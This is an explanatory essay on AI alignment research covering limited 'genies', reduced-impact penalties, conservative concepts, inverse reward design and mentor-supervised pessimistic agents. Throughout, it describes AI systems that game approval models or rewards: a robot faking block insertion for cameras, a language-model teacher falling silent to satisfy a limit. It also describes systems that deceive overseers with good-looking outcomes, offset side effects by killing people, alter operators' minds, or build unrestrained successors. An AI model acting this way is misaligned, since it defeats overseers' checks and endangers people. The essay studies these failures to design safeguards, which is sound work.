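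Optimization makes these mistakes matter more. Suppose someone attaches a language model to the Outcome Pump, which now keeps every future the model approves and resets all the others. The model approves every future in which the wish has come true, but it also mistakenly approves one in a million of the rest. If a proper rescue from the fire has a prior probability of 1 in 100, it is about 10,000 times as likely as a future that fools the model. But if the user wishes for the ten-year cure for cancer, which has a prior probability of 1 in a billion, a future that fools the model is about 1,000 times as likely as the cure. The model is equally accurate in both cases, and the result differs because the cure is so much less probable than the rescue.

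Something similar can happen in training, where developers often train one system to imitate people's judgments and a second to score well with the first. When people stop supplying new judgments, the first system stops improving, but the second can keep finding plans that the first rates too highly. Soares recalled an older version of this worry from Yudkowsky, in which an AI deliberately creates an outcome that looks good to people but isn't, to find out whether its goal is what they value or what they approve of.

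Image classifiers offer a partial analogy. They make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool them, even when the images would not fool a person. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is fairly hopeful about this, arguing that classifiers can still be reliable enough for real use, including on unfamiliar images. It still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motivations in AIs smarter than people. The hopeful lesson is most convincing when nobody is searching for the classifier's mistakes, but a powerful AI whose plans need a model's approval would be searching for that model's mistakes, whether or not anyone intended it.

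Barnett has the stronger argument about ordinary requests. Developers can now get a usable verdict on the exploding building without writing out human morality, and MIRI had treated getting such verdicts as a serious problem in its own right. Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares are right that a verdict only helps if the system acts on it, and that judgment as good as an ordinary person's may not be good enough for a far more capable planner. The evidence about GPT-4 doesn't settle how reliably training can make a system act on good verdicts in situations unlike those it was trained on. A language model attached to the pump would probably save the mother, but it could still fail badly with the wish about cancer.

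## Why did the author of the 2007 essay later argue for limited genies?

In February 2012 Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an AI that would do a small job and otherwise leave the world much as it would have been. Yudkowsky told him he was "on fundamentally the wrong track". By 2016 Yudkowsky was arguing that AIs of roughly this kind might be the wisest to build first, though he still held the objection he had made to Armstrong.

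### Armstrong's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, observed that the most important thing people can know about a superintelligent AI is its goals. But if an AI had very little impact, its goals would hardly matter, and the world would look much the same as if nobody had built it. Armstrong hoped that such an AI would give people time to correct their errors and perhaps help them turn an unsafe first design into a safe one.

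To measure impact, he imagined a "master" AI whose only action is to write the program for a second AI, the "disciple". The program passes through a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The master predicts the future with the disciple and the future in which the program is lost, and is penalized for the difference. It could compare them on a huge number of measurements, such as the GDP of every country and the pesticides farmers use on strawberries. If the disciple gets no reward for paperclips beyond the first thousand, a large enough penalty should make any grander plan not worth pursuing.

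Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out the effects of its own existence. He thought a huge penalty function over the world would lead to something that would "exert lots and lots of power". In an example from the same exchange, an AI's answer to a question makes the operator sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To cancel out that effect, the AI breaks out and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can.

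Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped Armstrong with the post, thought this objection failed. If the task is worth at most 1 point and the AI can always score 0 by doing nothing, it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. A penalty that reliably exceeds 1 for massive nanotechnology therefore rules out plans that use it. He added that the penalty depends on what the AI can predict, and a sneeze barely changes the predicted chance of a hurricane. Even so, he doubted that anyone could define impact in a way that left an AI both safe and generally useful.

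Another comment under *The mathematics of reduced impact* connected the proposal to the 2007 essay. The commenter wrote that the penalty is itself a wish, and that people can judge a wish only as far as they can think through the ways of fulfilling it. "Change as little as possible" might also be fulfilled in a harmful way that nobody foresaw, like the exploding gas main in the essay.

### From Friendly AI to bounded tasks

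Armstrong developed the idea further in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), which described an AI whose main parts were a utility function, a penalty function and a module for estimating probabilities. Yudkowsky was still focused on other things. In October 2013 he discussed strategy with several outsiders, including Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic (MIRI, 2014). Yudkowsky described MIRI's mission as making AI "friendly", since nobody else seemed to be doing it. He thought developers would have to design for this from the start, and he was much more pessimistic about adding it to a powerful system that already existed. He also thought that anyone who could reach a 90% guarantee of success could probably get to 99.99999% with slightly more effort.

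Two years later the limited approach had more support. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, written in 2015 (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), presented low impact as an alternative to finding goals that are safe in themselves. By then Armstrong was affiliated with MIRI as well as Oxford. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* reported that MIRI and related organizations had recently become more interested in sponsoring technical work on limited genies.

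Yudkowsky still thought a crude penalty was dangerous. In a discussion with Christiano on Arbital, he warned that a naive version would end with "the whole universe maximized to minimize 'impact'". In 2012 this had been a reason to abandon the approach, but now he treated it as one of the problems a good design would have to solve. He had come to suspect that a sovereign might be impossibly hard to build in practice, which made even a very difficult alternative worth considering.

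### What is a task-directed AGI?

People give a task-directed AGI limited orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Arbital's standard example is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink, which is an enormous task but a finite one. An order to "make the world more beautiful" has no end, because more effort could always add a little more beauty.

Arbital gives four reasons why such an AI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. One is that it can ask its operators questions before and during the work, such as whether fire engines and toy cars count. This helps only if the AI notices that the order is ambiguous.

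A genie's powers can also be limited. A sovereign would presumably improve its own abilities as far as it could, whereas painting cars takes only limited intelligence and equipment. One proposed type, the "behaviorist genie", would understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology but would have at most a very limited model of human minds. Such a genie should find it harder to manipulate people. But giving an AI a limited task doesn't limit the AI itself, so its designers have to build in the limits, which requires solving several safety problems.

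The task also gives the AI no reason to continue once all the cars are pink, provided that further effort doesn't make the result count as better. Mickey's broom didn't meet this condition, even though its score had an upper limit.

The last reason is that one safe task may be simpler to describe than everything people value. Of the reasons, this one conflicts most directly with the 2007 essay. It assumes that operators can find tasks that are both valuable and limited.

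### What does "just" rule out?

The operators want the AI to *just* paint the cars pink. Arbital gives many examples of what "just" has to rule out, most of which would satisfy some careless version of the order.

| What the AI does | Why the plan might score well |
|---|---|
| Paints everything pink | It can't miss anything that might count as a car |
| Paints cars white and shines pink light on them | They look pink, and white paint is cheaper |
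| Fills the reachable universe with tiny pink cars | There are more pink cars |
| Builds a second AI, which paints the cars and then fills the universe with them | The first AI has kept to its own limits |
| Alters people's brains so they don't notice the new colour | The paint job changes less of what people do |
| Freezes everything within reach | Almost nothing else changes |
| Uses poisonous paint | It costs less |

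The AI must also avoid shooting or running over people who stand between it and a car. It should ask before it develops new technology or takes control of new resources, and it shouldn't acquire more of either than the job requires. It also needs an abort button that stops both the AI and any machines it has released, such as tiny ones that do the painting.

Forbidding these plans one at a time would repeat the mistake of the Open-Source Wish Project. The hope is that a few general restraints would exclude most of them together. Arbital proposes that the AI stay close to approved examples (conservatism), change little else (low impact), stop when the job is done well enough (mild optimization) and ask about doubtful cases. One restraint might not be enough, since an AI could choose the altered brains or the frozen world *because* it was trying to have a low impact.

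Before any restraint can help, the AI has to know what the task is. Suppose the operator holds a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and says "do this". The AI receives only a grid of coloured dots. It might conclude that it should produce more pink dots, or get people to show it more pictures. A commenter reported a similar real case, heard from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her team had trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, in a position that made it look to the cameras as if it were inside. Giving the robot information about its joint positions apparently fixed the problem. The fix was easy because the researchers could see the block themselves.

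### Why build a limited AI at all?

The case for a task-directed AGI depends on there being some limited task that would make a lasting difference to humanity's prospects. Yudkowsky calls such a task a pivotal act. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes his definition, "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and warns against stretching the term to cover anything merely useful.

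In one example from Arbital's *Pivotal act*, a genie scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would live through about 27 years for every day outside. They would still have to work out how to make more powerful AI safe, and they might fail. But they would have almost unlimited time to check their work, instead of racing the rest of the world at equal speed. The genie would not need to know what a good future looks like, because the researchers would work on that afterwards.

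This task requires far more of the genie than painting cars does. The simulations would have to be accurate enough that the researchers didn't go mad, and Arbital lists telling an AI what counts as accurate enough as an open problem. The genie would also have to be powerful. In 2007 Yudkowsky exempted weak genies from his argument, but in *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that nobody had managed to name a "pivotal weak act", one that an AI could perform without being powerful enough to be dangerous. If he is right, the 2007 argument applies to any genie worth building.

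A pivotal act is also hard to reconcile with low impact. Arbital's answer is that the AI should avoid *needless* effects and tell its operators about the large ones it expects. Armstrong proposed a more ingenious approach in *High impact from low impact* (2015). Two AIs each work out one coordinate for a laser aimed at an asteroid, and each assumes that the other's signal will be scrambled. Each concludes that the laser will miss, so giving the correct number seems to have almost no effect. Both numbers get through and the laser destroys the asteroid. Armstrong admitted that the scheme doesn't stop one of the AIs from building another agent that behaves well if the signal is scrambled, as its maker assumes, and wildly if it isn't.

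Other critics worry about who would perform the act. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that many institutions acting together could bring about the same result, though coordinating them would be very difficult. It argues that aiming for this is safer than having one laboratory plan to do it alone, because of how other laboratories and armed forces would react to such a plan. This objection doesn't count against limited AI itself, since several institutions could use limited AIs too.

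### How much easier was it supposed to be?

The hope expressed on Arbital was to reduce the problem to an "insanely difficult" one, which would not guarantee success. In the discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky compared a sovereign with a system that gets short-term goals from people, works conservatively or with little unnecessary impact, and describes its plans and their likely consequences so that people can check them. He thought it more than 50% likely that building a sovereign, and knowing that one has built it, is a lot harder.

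That figure is only about which system is harder, not the chance that either would work. He also granted that nearly all the difficulty might come from problems the two share, such as getting an AI to do anything its makers specify, or ensuring that its goals survive when it modifies itself. In that case a sovereign might be only 1% harder. An early draft of Arbital's entry included the worry that the reduction in difficulty "might be merely illusory".

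Yudkowsky therefore advised people to think about sovereigns first, even if they meant to build a genie. If they started with a small task, they might never notice the harder problems. Thinking about a sovereign would let them list all of those problems and then check which ones a particular genie would avoid.

### Which premise did he give up?

The 2007 argument rests on the premises that judging whether a path is acceptable takes the wisher's values, and that the wisher can't predict which of those values a path will involve. The plan for a limited genie is based on the idea that these premises don't always hold. An AI could reject a plan to flood the town because it would change too much, without knowing that floods are bad. It would also reject some harmless plans, but people can put up with that. When a value judgment is needed, the AI can describe its plan to the operator, who then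 judges that plan instead of having to imagine every possible one beforehand.

Yudkowsky still held that human values have no short description, but his view of how much an AI must know to do a task safely changed. The 2007 essay implies that to do any task safely, a powerful genie needs about as much information as it would take to describe everything a person values. His later view is that an AI with the right restraints might need much less for some useful tasks.

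The AI would still need some knowledge of its operators' values. According to Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification*, the AI must be able to recognize outcomes in which it has done the task and find an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects. The operators must then be able to confirm, by asking further questions, that the plan is acceptable. For this the AI needs "as much value identification as is needed" to have some idea of which worlds the operators would accept afterwards. For the pink cars, it would at least have to know that they wouldn't accept a world with dead pedestrians. The entry doesn't estimate how much more it would need to know.

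Christiano doubted that the saving was real. He saw little hope of writing an instruction such as "do no harm" without relying on predictions of what the user would call harm. An AI that could make such predictions could also predict which instructions its user would give, so it wouldn't have to wait for them. The genie, by contrast, needs a person to make every medium-term or long-term decision. If those people need advice from other AIs, which also need decisions from people, the human effort could grow exponentially.

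Yudkowsky replied that some things people want are much easier to learn than others. For example, a cautious genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what humanity would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. He also thought that accurate prediction could itself be dangerous. An AI looking for plans its operator would approve might find one that would kill the operator, and correctly predict that the operator would approve it by mistake.

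Language models have since become good at predicting ordinary human judgments, which supports Christiano's view that an AI can learn much of this from people. But this progress doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about plans that people approve by mistake. His own genie has the same problem, because its operators also have to approve its plans.

### The temptation of the operators

Arbital calls the main disadvantage of a task-directed AGI "moral hazard", meaning that the AI may tempt the people who control it. A sovereign's builders face this temptation chiefly during development, when they may not yet have any special power over others, because the sovereign no longer takes their orders once it is running. A genie's operators, however, already have a powerful AI that follows their orders, and they choose its next task each time it finishes one.

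Even a small risk of misuse adds up over many orders. If each order carried a 1% chance that the operators would misuse the AI (an invented figure), the chance of at least one misuse in a hundred independent orders would be about 63%. Asking the operators for approval doesn't help, because they are the ones who are tempted. The genie could commit a crime by doing exactly what they meant, with no side effects.

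## Can an AI be kept to familiar results and familiar methods?

Conservatism is the restraint that most directly guards against outcomes nobody thought to forbid. A conservative AI uses methods people have already approved and produces results very similar to ones they have approved. If the earlier results were safe, similar ones probably will be too, even if nobody has told the AI what made them safe.

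Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains the idea with a guessing game. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and reveals that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 don't. Several rules fit all seven answers:

| Rule | How many numbers from 1 to 100 it accepts |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

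A program that looks for the simplest rule will settle on "all odd numbers", which also accepts −1 and $9^{999}$, though these have little in common with the examples except being odd. A rule that accepts only the listed examples avoids such strange cases but also excludes anything new. A conservative concept lies between the two and is fairly simple while accepting as little as possible. There is no exact point at which to stop narrowing. One reader of Arbital doubted that four examples were enough to justify using the definition of a prime, which may be no simpler than the list.

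The same choice arises with goals. A very early proposal for aligning AI was to train it on smiling faces. An AI that learned the simplest rule might turn all matter within reach into microscopic smiley faces, because far more of those would fit. An AI that learned a conservative rule would make only smiles on people feeling pleasure, and if its methods were also conservative, it might do so by giving people heroin. Arbital presents this as closer to the intended goal, though still far from safe.

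### The burrito problem

Suppose the operators want a burrito that is safe to eat. They show the AI five burritos and five other objects. The simplest rule that separates the two groups has no clause about poison, because no example required one. The operators could add poisoned burritos labeled as wrong, but as with patching a wish, each addition might rule out only one poison. If they added a burrito containing botulinum toxin, the AI might use ricin. If they added one with ricin, it might use radioactive iodine.

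A conservative rule instead draws a narrow boundary around the good examples. None of the five burritos contained botulinum, ricin or radioactive iodine, so a narrow enough boundary excludes all three, along with poisons the operators have never heard of. The boundary must still be wide enough to include a sixth burrito, which won't match any of the five molecule for molecule.

Some readers thought this described any classifier designed to strongly avoid false positives (things it wrongly accepts). One suggested penalizing a wrong acceptance 100 times as heavily as a wrong rejection. But the rule "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven labelled numbers, so a heavier penalty for mistakes on them wouldn't change the result. The penalty has to depend on how much the rule accepts beyond the examples.

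Classifiers that can answer "I don't know" address this problem. An ordinary classifier trained on cats and dogs assigns every possible image to one or the other, including random static. A designer can discourage this by choosing the classifier with the lowest total cost:

$$\text{cost} = \text{errors} + \lambda \times \text{complexity} + \mu \times \text{size of the accepted region}$$

The numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much simplicity and narrowness matter. The designer can calculate the size of the accepted region exactly for a short series of yes-or-no tests, but has to estimate it for a neural network that classifies images, because there are far too many possible images to check.

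A narrow boundary also has to enclose the right things. A poisoned burrito and a safe one can produce identical camera images, so the AI needs a concept of the physical burritos that cause its images. The robot that held its block in a position where it only looked inserted would not have been helped by a narrower boundary around successful images, because its misleading image looked like a success. Data on its joint positions gave that robot the information it lacked, but cameras and joint sensors cannot detect ricin in a burrito.

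### Cooking or nanotechnology?

An AI that is conservative about methods would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them instead of building a nanomachine to assemble one. Ordinary cooking rarely produces ricin, so a familiar method gives some protection when the AI's concept of a burrito is faulty. In another of Arbital's examples, an AI in a video game watches people run around and then has to move a box across a room. It can fly, but a conservative plan keeps it on the ground.

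Limiting an AI to familiar methods could also make up for faults in other restraints. If a rule against large side effects had a loophole, the AI might plan to turn everything within reach into pink cars. The limit on methods could still block that plan, because it would include steps that no approved plan has ever included, such as taking stars apart for material.

Sometimes the unusual method is better. For example, a nanomachine might make the burrito with fewer side effects than any kitchen could. The AI could then keep the plan but flag the unusual step for its operator to check, though this helps only to the extent that the operator can judge the step.

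### Where could a narrow boundary fail?

A powerful search may find the rare dangerous case even among the options a narrow rule allows. Suppose a rule accepts a million burrito recipes, of which ten are dangerous. An AI that picked recipes at random would choose a dangerous one about once in 100,000 tries, but an AI that picked the cheapest might choose one every time, if whatever makes it dangerous also makes it cheap.

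Arbital suggests treating a case as unusual if it is the only accepted one with the property the search is looking for. If the AI searched for the cheapest recipe, for example, the recipe it found would need checking. But everything the AI plans is special in that the AI planned it, so this definition might flag everything.

Similarity also depends on what one compares. Molecule for molecule, a bean burrito with a milligram of botulinum toxin is more like an ordinary bean burrito than a chicken burrito is. Counting any substance absent from the examples as a major difference would rule out the toxin, but it would also rule out a new spice. To accept the spice and reject the toxin, the AI has to know which differences matter to people. The same problem arises with plans. Buying all the flour in a country is an unfamiliar plan, even though each purchase of flour is a familiar step.

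The restraint is also most limiting where a powerful AI would be most useful. A strictly conservative AI could test existing cancer drugs by established procedures, but it wouldn't produce a cure that required a new kind of treatment. If the AI flagged unusual steps instead of avoiding them, the operators might have to check most of the plan.

### Could a learner pick up caution by itself?

In a comment on the burrito problem, Christiano (2016) suggested that the AI should consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make the thing most likely to be one, without a separate rule telling it to be conservative. Yudkowsky doubted that this would be enough. If the good examples were fresh and the bad ones stale, the AI might remove every trace of staleness and keep going in the same direction, well past any normal burrito. It might also find a weird object whose appearance made people absolutely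 certain it was a burrito. He allowed that considering enough meanings might produce conservatism in practice, but thought that building it in directly might be easier for systems not far above human ability.

Three days later, Christiano (2016) distinguished two situations. In the first, people hope that the AI will extend the concept "burrito" as they intended, and he felt hopeless about that. In the second, they have a judge, a process they can run that reliably identifies burritos when given enough time. An AI rewarded by this judge has a reason to avoid doubtful cases. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the AI can learn it and collect the reward by making only definite burritos, so nobody needs to design the caution separately.

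Yudkowsky asked whether the judge was supposed to be a machine that the AI couldn't tamper with and that could detect poisons unknown to its builders. Christiano replied that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the AI. If it checked 1% of the burritos, it could use 50 times as much computing on each as the AI did and increase total computing by only 50%. He still thought the biggest open problem in his approach was finding a strategy that let the judge win.

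Elsewhere on Arbital, a commenter argued that how well AIs can learn such restraints is an empirical question. The reply was that the experiments might come too late or test the wrong thing. A simple system can seem to have learned a concept perfectly when it is tested on problems just like those it trained on, but this doesn't show how it will behave once it has options nobody tested.

Christiano's argument is convincing if there is a good judge, because the AI then does better by being cautious. But the burrito problem is hard because the people labelling the examples may not know about every poison, and a judge who didn't know about the same poisons would reward the AI for a poisonous burrito.

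### Why would a robot avoid lava it has never seen?

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned a similar idea into a working program. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what a robot does, while thinking of a map with dirt, grass and a target. The robot then meets lava, which the designer never considered. Instead of taking the written rule as final, it treats the rule as evidence about what the designer wanted on the original map:

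$$P(\text{written rule} \mid \text{true goal}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{average true reward on the original map})$$

Here the average true reward is what the robot would earn on average by the designer's real standards if it followed the written rule. The number $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rules. The robot works backwards from the written rule to estimate how plausible each possible true goal is.

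Suppose the true value of a square of lava might be −10, 0 or +1. The original map has no lava, so the written rule would have worked equally well in all three cases, and the robot can't tell which is true. It plans for the worst plausible case, −10, and so walks around the lava without having been told that lava is dangerous.

In the tests, 5% of the new map was lava, and the cautious robot entered it much less often than one that took the designer's rule literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 measurements for each square. It still did well if the rule used those measurements directly. Both robots did worse if a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot also had to reason from the sorted squares, which made it harder to work out which true goals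 were plausible.

The method therefore depended heavily on the features, as the objection about similarity would suggest. It assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that it would probably fail if the only features were the terrain's colour values. The robot was also cautious about anything new, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava.

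### Agents that assume the worst

The researchers' test world, Lavaland, is a small grid. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) asked what would keep an agent cautious in a world of any complexity. Their agent assigns a probability to each of many models of how the world works. Starting with the most probable, it adds models to a set until their combined probability passes a threshold $\beta$ (unrelated to the robot's $\beta$). It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across these models. A trusted mentor, who may be a person, sometimes chooses actions for it.

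The safety proof concerns any event *E* that has never happened. Take the true model of the world and change it so that all reward stops forever once *E* happens. Nothing the agent has observed can count against the altered model, because so far it has made exactly the same predictions as the true one. If the altered model is among those the agent keeps, every plan that causes *E* has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses a different plan or lets the mentor act. Writing $w_E$ for the altered model's initial probability, the result is

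$$P(\text{agent is the first to cause } E) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

If $w_E$ is one in a million (an invented figure), reducing this risk to 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. The designers need a mentor who won't cause *E*, but they don't need to describe *E* to the agent or even think of it.

Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor and defers to the mentor less and less. It can do better than the mentor if, for example, the mentor tosses a coin to pick heads or tails and heads gives twice the reward. The agent then ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter gave no limit on how long any of this takes, and the full calculation is impractical in a complicated world.

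### Is it enough to imitate people?

A simpler approach is to penalize an AI for departing from a model of trusted human behaviour. Developers do something similar when they use rewards to train language models. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this restraint is weakest in new situations. If the model was trained on no examples of how people act after some event, it will assign some probability to their doing something odd, particularly if the odd behaviour is simple. An AI seeking reward can then adopt that behaviour and incur only a small penalty.

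They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model that played both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to get replies with a positive tone, and capped how far it could depart from the original model over a whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, the student then tended to say nothing either, and each empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Switching to silence used most of the permitted departure, and staying silent afterward used very little. Another language model, GPT-3.5, rated the original teacher better than the trained one in about 85% of comparisons under the tighter cap and 89% under the looser one.

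The experiment shows that an AI can stay within a numerical limit on unfamiliar behaviour while acting as hardly any human teacher would, although the silent teacher harmed nobody and is far from being a dangerous AI. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and asks for help when these probabilities add up to too little. They know of no practical way to build one at the scale of a language model.

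### Newer designs for unfamiliar situations

The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a more direct test of familiarity. It works out what an ordinary learning program would do, then looks for a past situation in which that action is known to be acceptable. If it finds one similar enough to the current situation, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks for help. Under the paper's assumptions, the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero over time.

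*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that can only act or abstain and has nobody to ask. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn which actions are worthwhile. If situations keep coming from the same source, it can learn while avoiding irreparable errors, but this guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of features grows. With ten possible values per feature, two features give 100 combinations and ten give 10 billion, so most situations will have no close precedent.

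*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the pessimistic agent. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −*L* is possible, where *L* is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its predicted average reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. If *L* is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in the mentor, even if every other future would earn the maximum reward.

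Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. The chance of starting such a demonstration is 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but a shrinking share of steps. They also proved that, when it acts on its own, it is never the first to cause an event *E* if

$$L \ge 2^{K(E) + C}$$

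where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes *E* from the agent's history, and *C* is a fixed constant. Leaving *C* aside, a 20-bit event requires an *L* of about a million, and a 100-bit event about $10^{30}$.

The length of a description of human values therefore matters again, though in a different way than in 2007. If *E* is "something people care about is destroyed", its description may be so long that no usable *L* covers it. But *L* can be much smaller if a simpler event that no mentor has caused, such as the release of a machine that copies itself, must always happen before the disaster. The agent then hands over control when it reaches that simpler event. If the disaster consisted entirely of familiar events, no earlier event would trigger this handover.

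The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly, and it has not been tested in experiments. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, and the mentor might be unable to prevent this. Because the guarantee covers good events as well as bad ones, the agent may be unable to achieve anything that no mentor could achieve. More capable mentors would allow it to do more, but someone would first have to show that those mentors were safe.

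## Can an AI avoid side effects without knowing which ones are bad?

A limit on how much an AI changes the world might stop it from buying all the flour in a country, whereas restricting it to familiar steps wouldn't. The hope behind low impact is that "big change" is a simpler idea than "bad change", so an AI could recognize a big change without knowing what people care about. A general limit would also cover powers the AI acquires later, which a list of forbidden effects might not.

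Most proposals have the same form:

$$\text{total score} = \text{task score} - \lambda \times \text{distance from the baseline}$$

The baseline is a comparison world, usually the one that would have existed if the AI had done nothing. Designers have to choose the baseline, how to measure distance from it, and the weight $\lambda$ given to that distance. In the earlier example, fifty extra buckets gained the broom 0.0009 points and flooded the workshop. If the flood counts as a distance of 1, any $\lambda$ above 0.0009 makes the penalty for the extra buckets larger than the gain.

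### How can a simple penalty go wrong?

The most obvious measure of distance is the number of things the AI affects. But even twitching a thumb moves atoms, and their gravity pulls very slightly on everything else, eventually including the far side of the galaxy. Every action therefore affects everything and gets the same penalty, so the penalty can't influence which action the AI chooses. Testing might not reveal this problem, because an AI with a crude model of the world detects few connections between its actions and distant objects. The penalty could work well until the model improves.

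Measuring how far things move, instead of counting them, causes problems in chaotic systems such as the weather, where tiny differences soon grow into large ones. If anything the AI does will eventually rearrange all the air in the atmosphere, a deliberate hurricane may add almost nothing to the total. The AI could count only the changes it can predict, as Christiano assumed in his reply about the sneeze and the hurricane. But a measure that tracked people one by one might then permit a poison if the AI couldn't predict who its victims would be.

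Offsetting is a different kind of failure. Suppose the AI cures cancer and its measure of side effects includes the number of deaths per year. The cure moves that number away from the baseline, and the AI can move it back by killing about as many people as it saved.

An AI could also lower its penalty by freezing the world, as in the list of bad paint jobs, or by altering its programmers' minds so that they do whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle. An AI that expects further tasks might use the paint job to secretly set up a weather-control system, so that its later work disturbs the weather less.

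Armstrong noticed a problem that arises when two AIs share a task and either would take over all of it if the other stopped. Each calculates that the result would be nearly the same without its contribution, so each counts itself as harmless, however much they change together. A single AI might create this situation by building its own backup.

### Why is noticing pink paint allowed?

Someone who asks an AI to paint cars pink expects other people to notice the cars. A cure for cancer should leave people feeling healthier, and it will also raise the population and cut hospitals' income. An AI that counts all these effects as side effects has a reason to prevent them. The designers could exempt any effect that follows from completing the task, but then the AI could use paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the cars are pink, because the copying also follows from the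 paint job.

The noticing is obviously acceptable and the copying isn't, but that judgment depends on human values. If the AI needs to know which consequences people would accept, low impact loses the simplicity that made it attractive.

One possible approach is for the AI to compare a plan's side effects with those the task usually has. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice, and very few lead to self-copying machines, so the AI could treat the copying as an unusually large consequence for this kind of task. But operators who told an AI to shut down a nuclear power plant would want it to release as little radioactivity as it could, not the amount typical of shutdowns.

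The choice of what to measure raises the same difficulty. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses an example of Armstrong's in which an AI's work slightly unbalances the Earth and, over a billion years, shifts the orbits of the planets. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that designers can't say which changes matter without drawing on human values.

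This argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that the AI needs *all* human values. For a single task, the operators might list the few large consequences they want to allow, which would be much shorter than a description of human morality. Such a list is also safer than the patched wishes of the Open-Source Wish Project, because forgetting to allow something will usually just make the AI do too little, while a genie may do anything people forget to forbid. This advantage disappears if the AI can offset the consequences of its actions, because it might then kill people to cancel a fall in the death rate that nobody remembered to allow.

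### Comparing futures with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein write the total score as $U = u - \mu R$, where *u* is the task score, *R* is the penalty and $\mu$ is the weight. They cap *u* at a level that is fairly easy to approach and leave *R* uncapped, so that no task score can offset the penalty for an enormous impact. For the baseline, they use the device from Armstrong's 2012 post, a start signal that random noise has a tiny chance of blocking. Let *X* mean that the signal arrives and $\neg X$ that it doesn't.

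*R* compares the probabilities of different futures, so many chaotic effects barely change it. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and then swings a very close election. The result matters a great deal, but nobody could have predicted it from the breakfast, so it adds almost nothing to *R*.

As in the 2012 post, they describe a future by a huge number of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Nobody needs to care about most of these, but an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing many of them. If $V_w$ is the full list of values in world *w*, one possible penalty is

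$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

This is the largest change that the AI makes to the probability of any one complete list. The formula gives a high penalty to an AI that forces the world into one exact state, but hardly any to one that controls half of it. Suppose there are only 100 measurements, each a yes-or-no fact as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the AI takes control of 50 of them. The other 50 still vary freely, so every complete list remains very unlikely, and *R* is only about one in a quadrillion. Adding up the changes over all the lists would fix the problem in this example. Armstrong and Levinstein present the formula as one option and allow for softer versions.

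Another proposed test of an AI's impact is whether knowing that the AI was on would make much difference to the expected score on any of a large set of utility functions. A further proposal is to measure how much data from the future an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had ever been on. Needing more data means the impact was lower, so designers would have to make the penalty shrink as the amount of data grows.

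Their most interesting idea lets an AI achieve a large intended effect without anyone having to specify which of its consequences are acceptable. Suppose an AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and if the AI is off, a random choice takes its place. If the chosen stock turns out to be the best of them all, the owners make an announcement. The penalty compares only futures in which they make it, so it compares a world where the AI picked the winner with one where a random choice did. The owners get rich in both, so their wealth and its normal consequences add nothing to the penalty. But if the AI also seized the stock exchange, that would count in full.

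This works because success without the AI is reasonably likely, at one in a thousand. The method has the same limit as the gentle setting of the Outcome Pump, since a world where a random choice cures cancer is too strange to be a useful comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments, and they warn that the message itself could still be dangerous.

### Two vases

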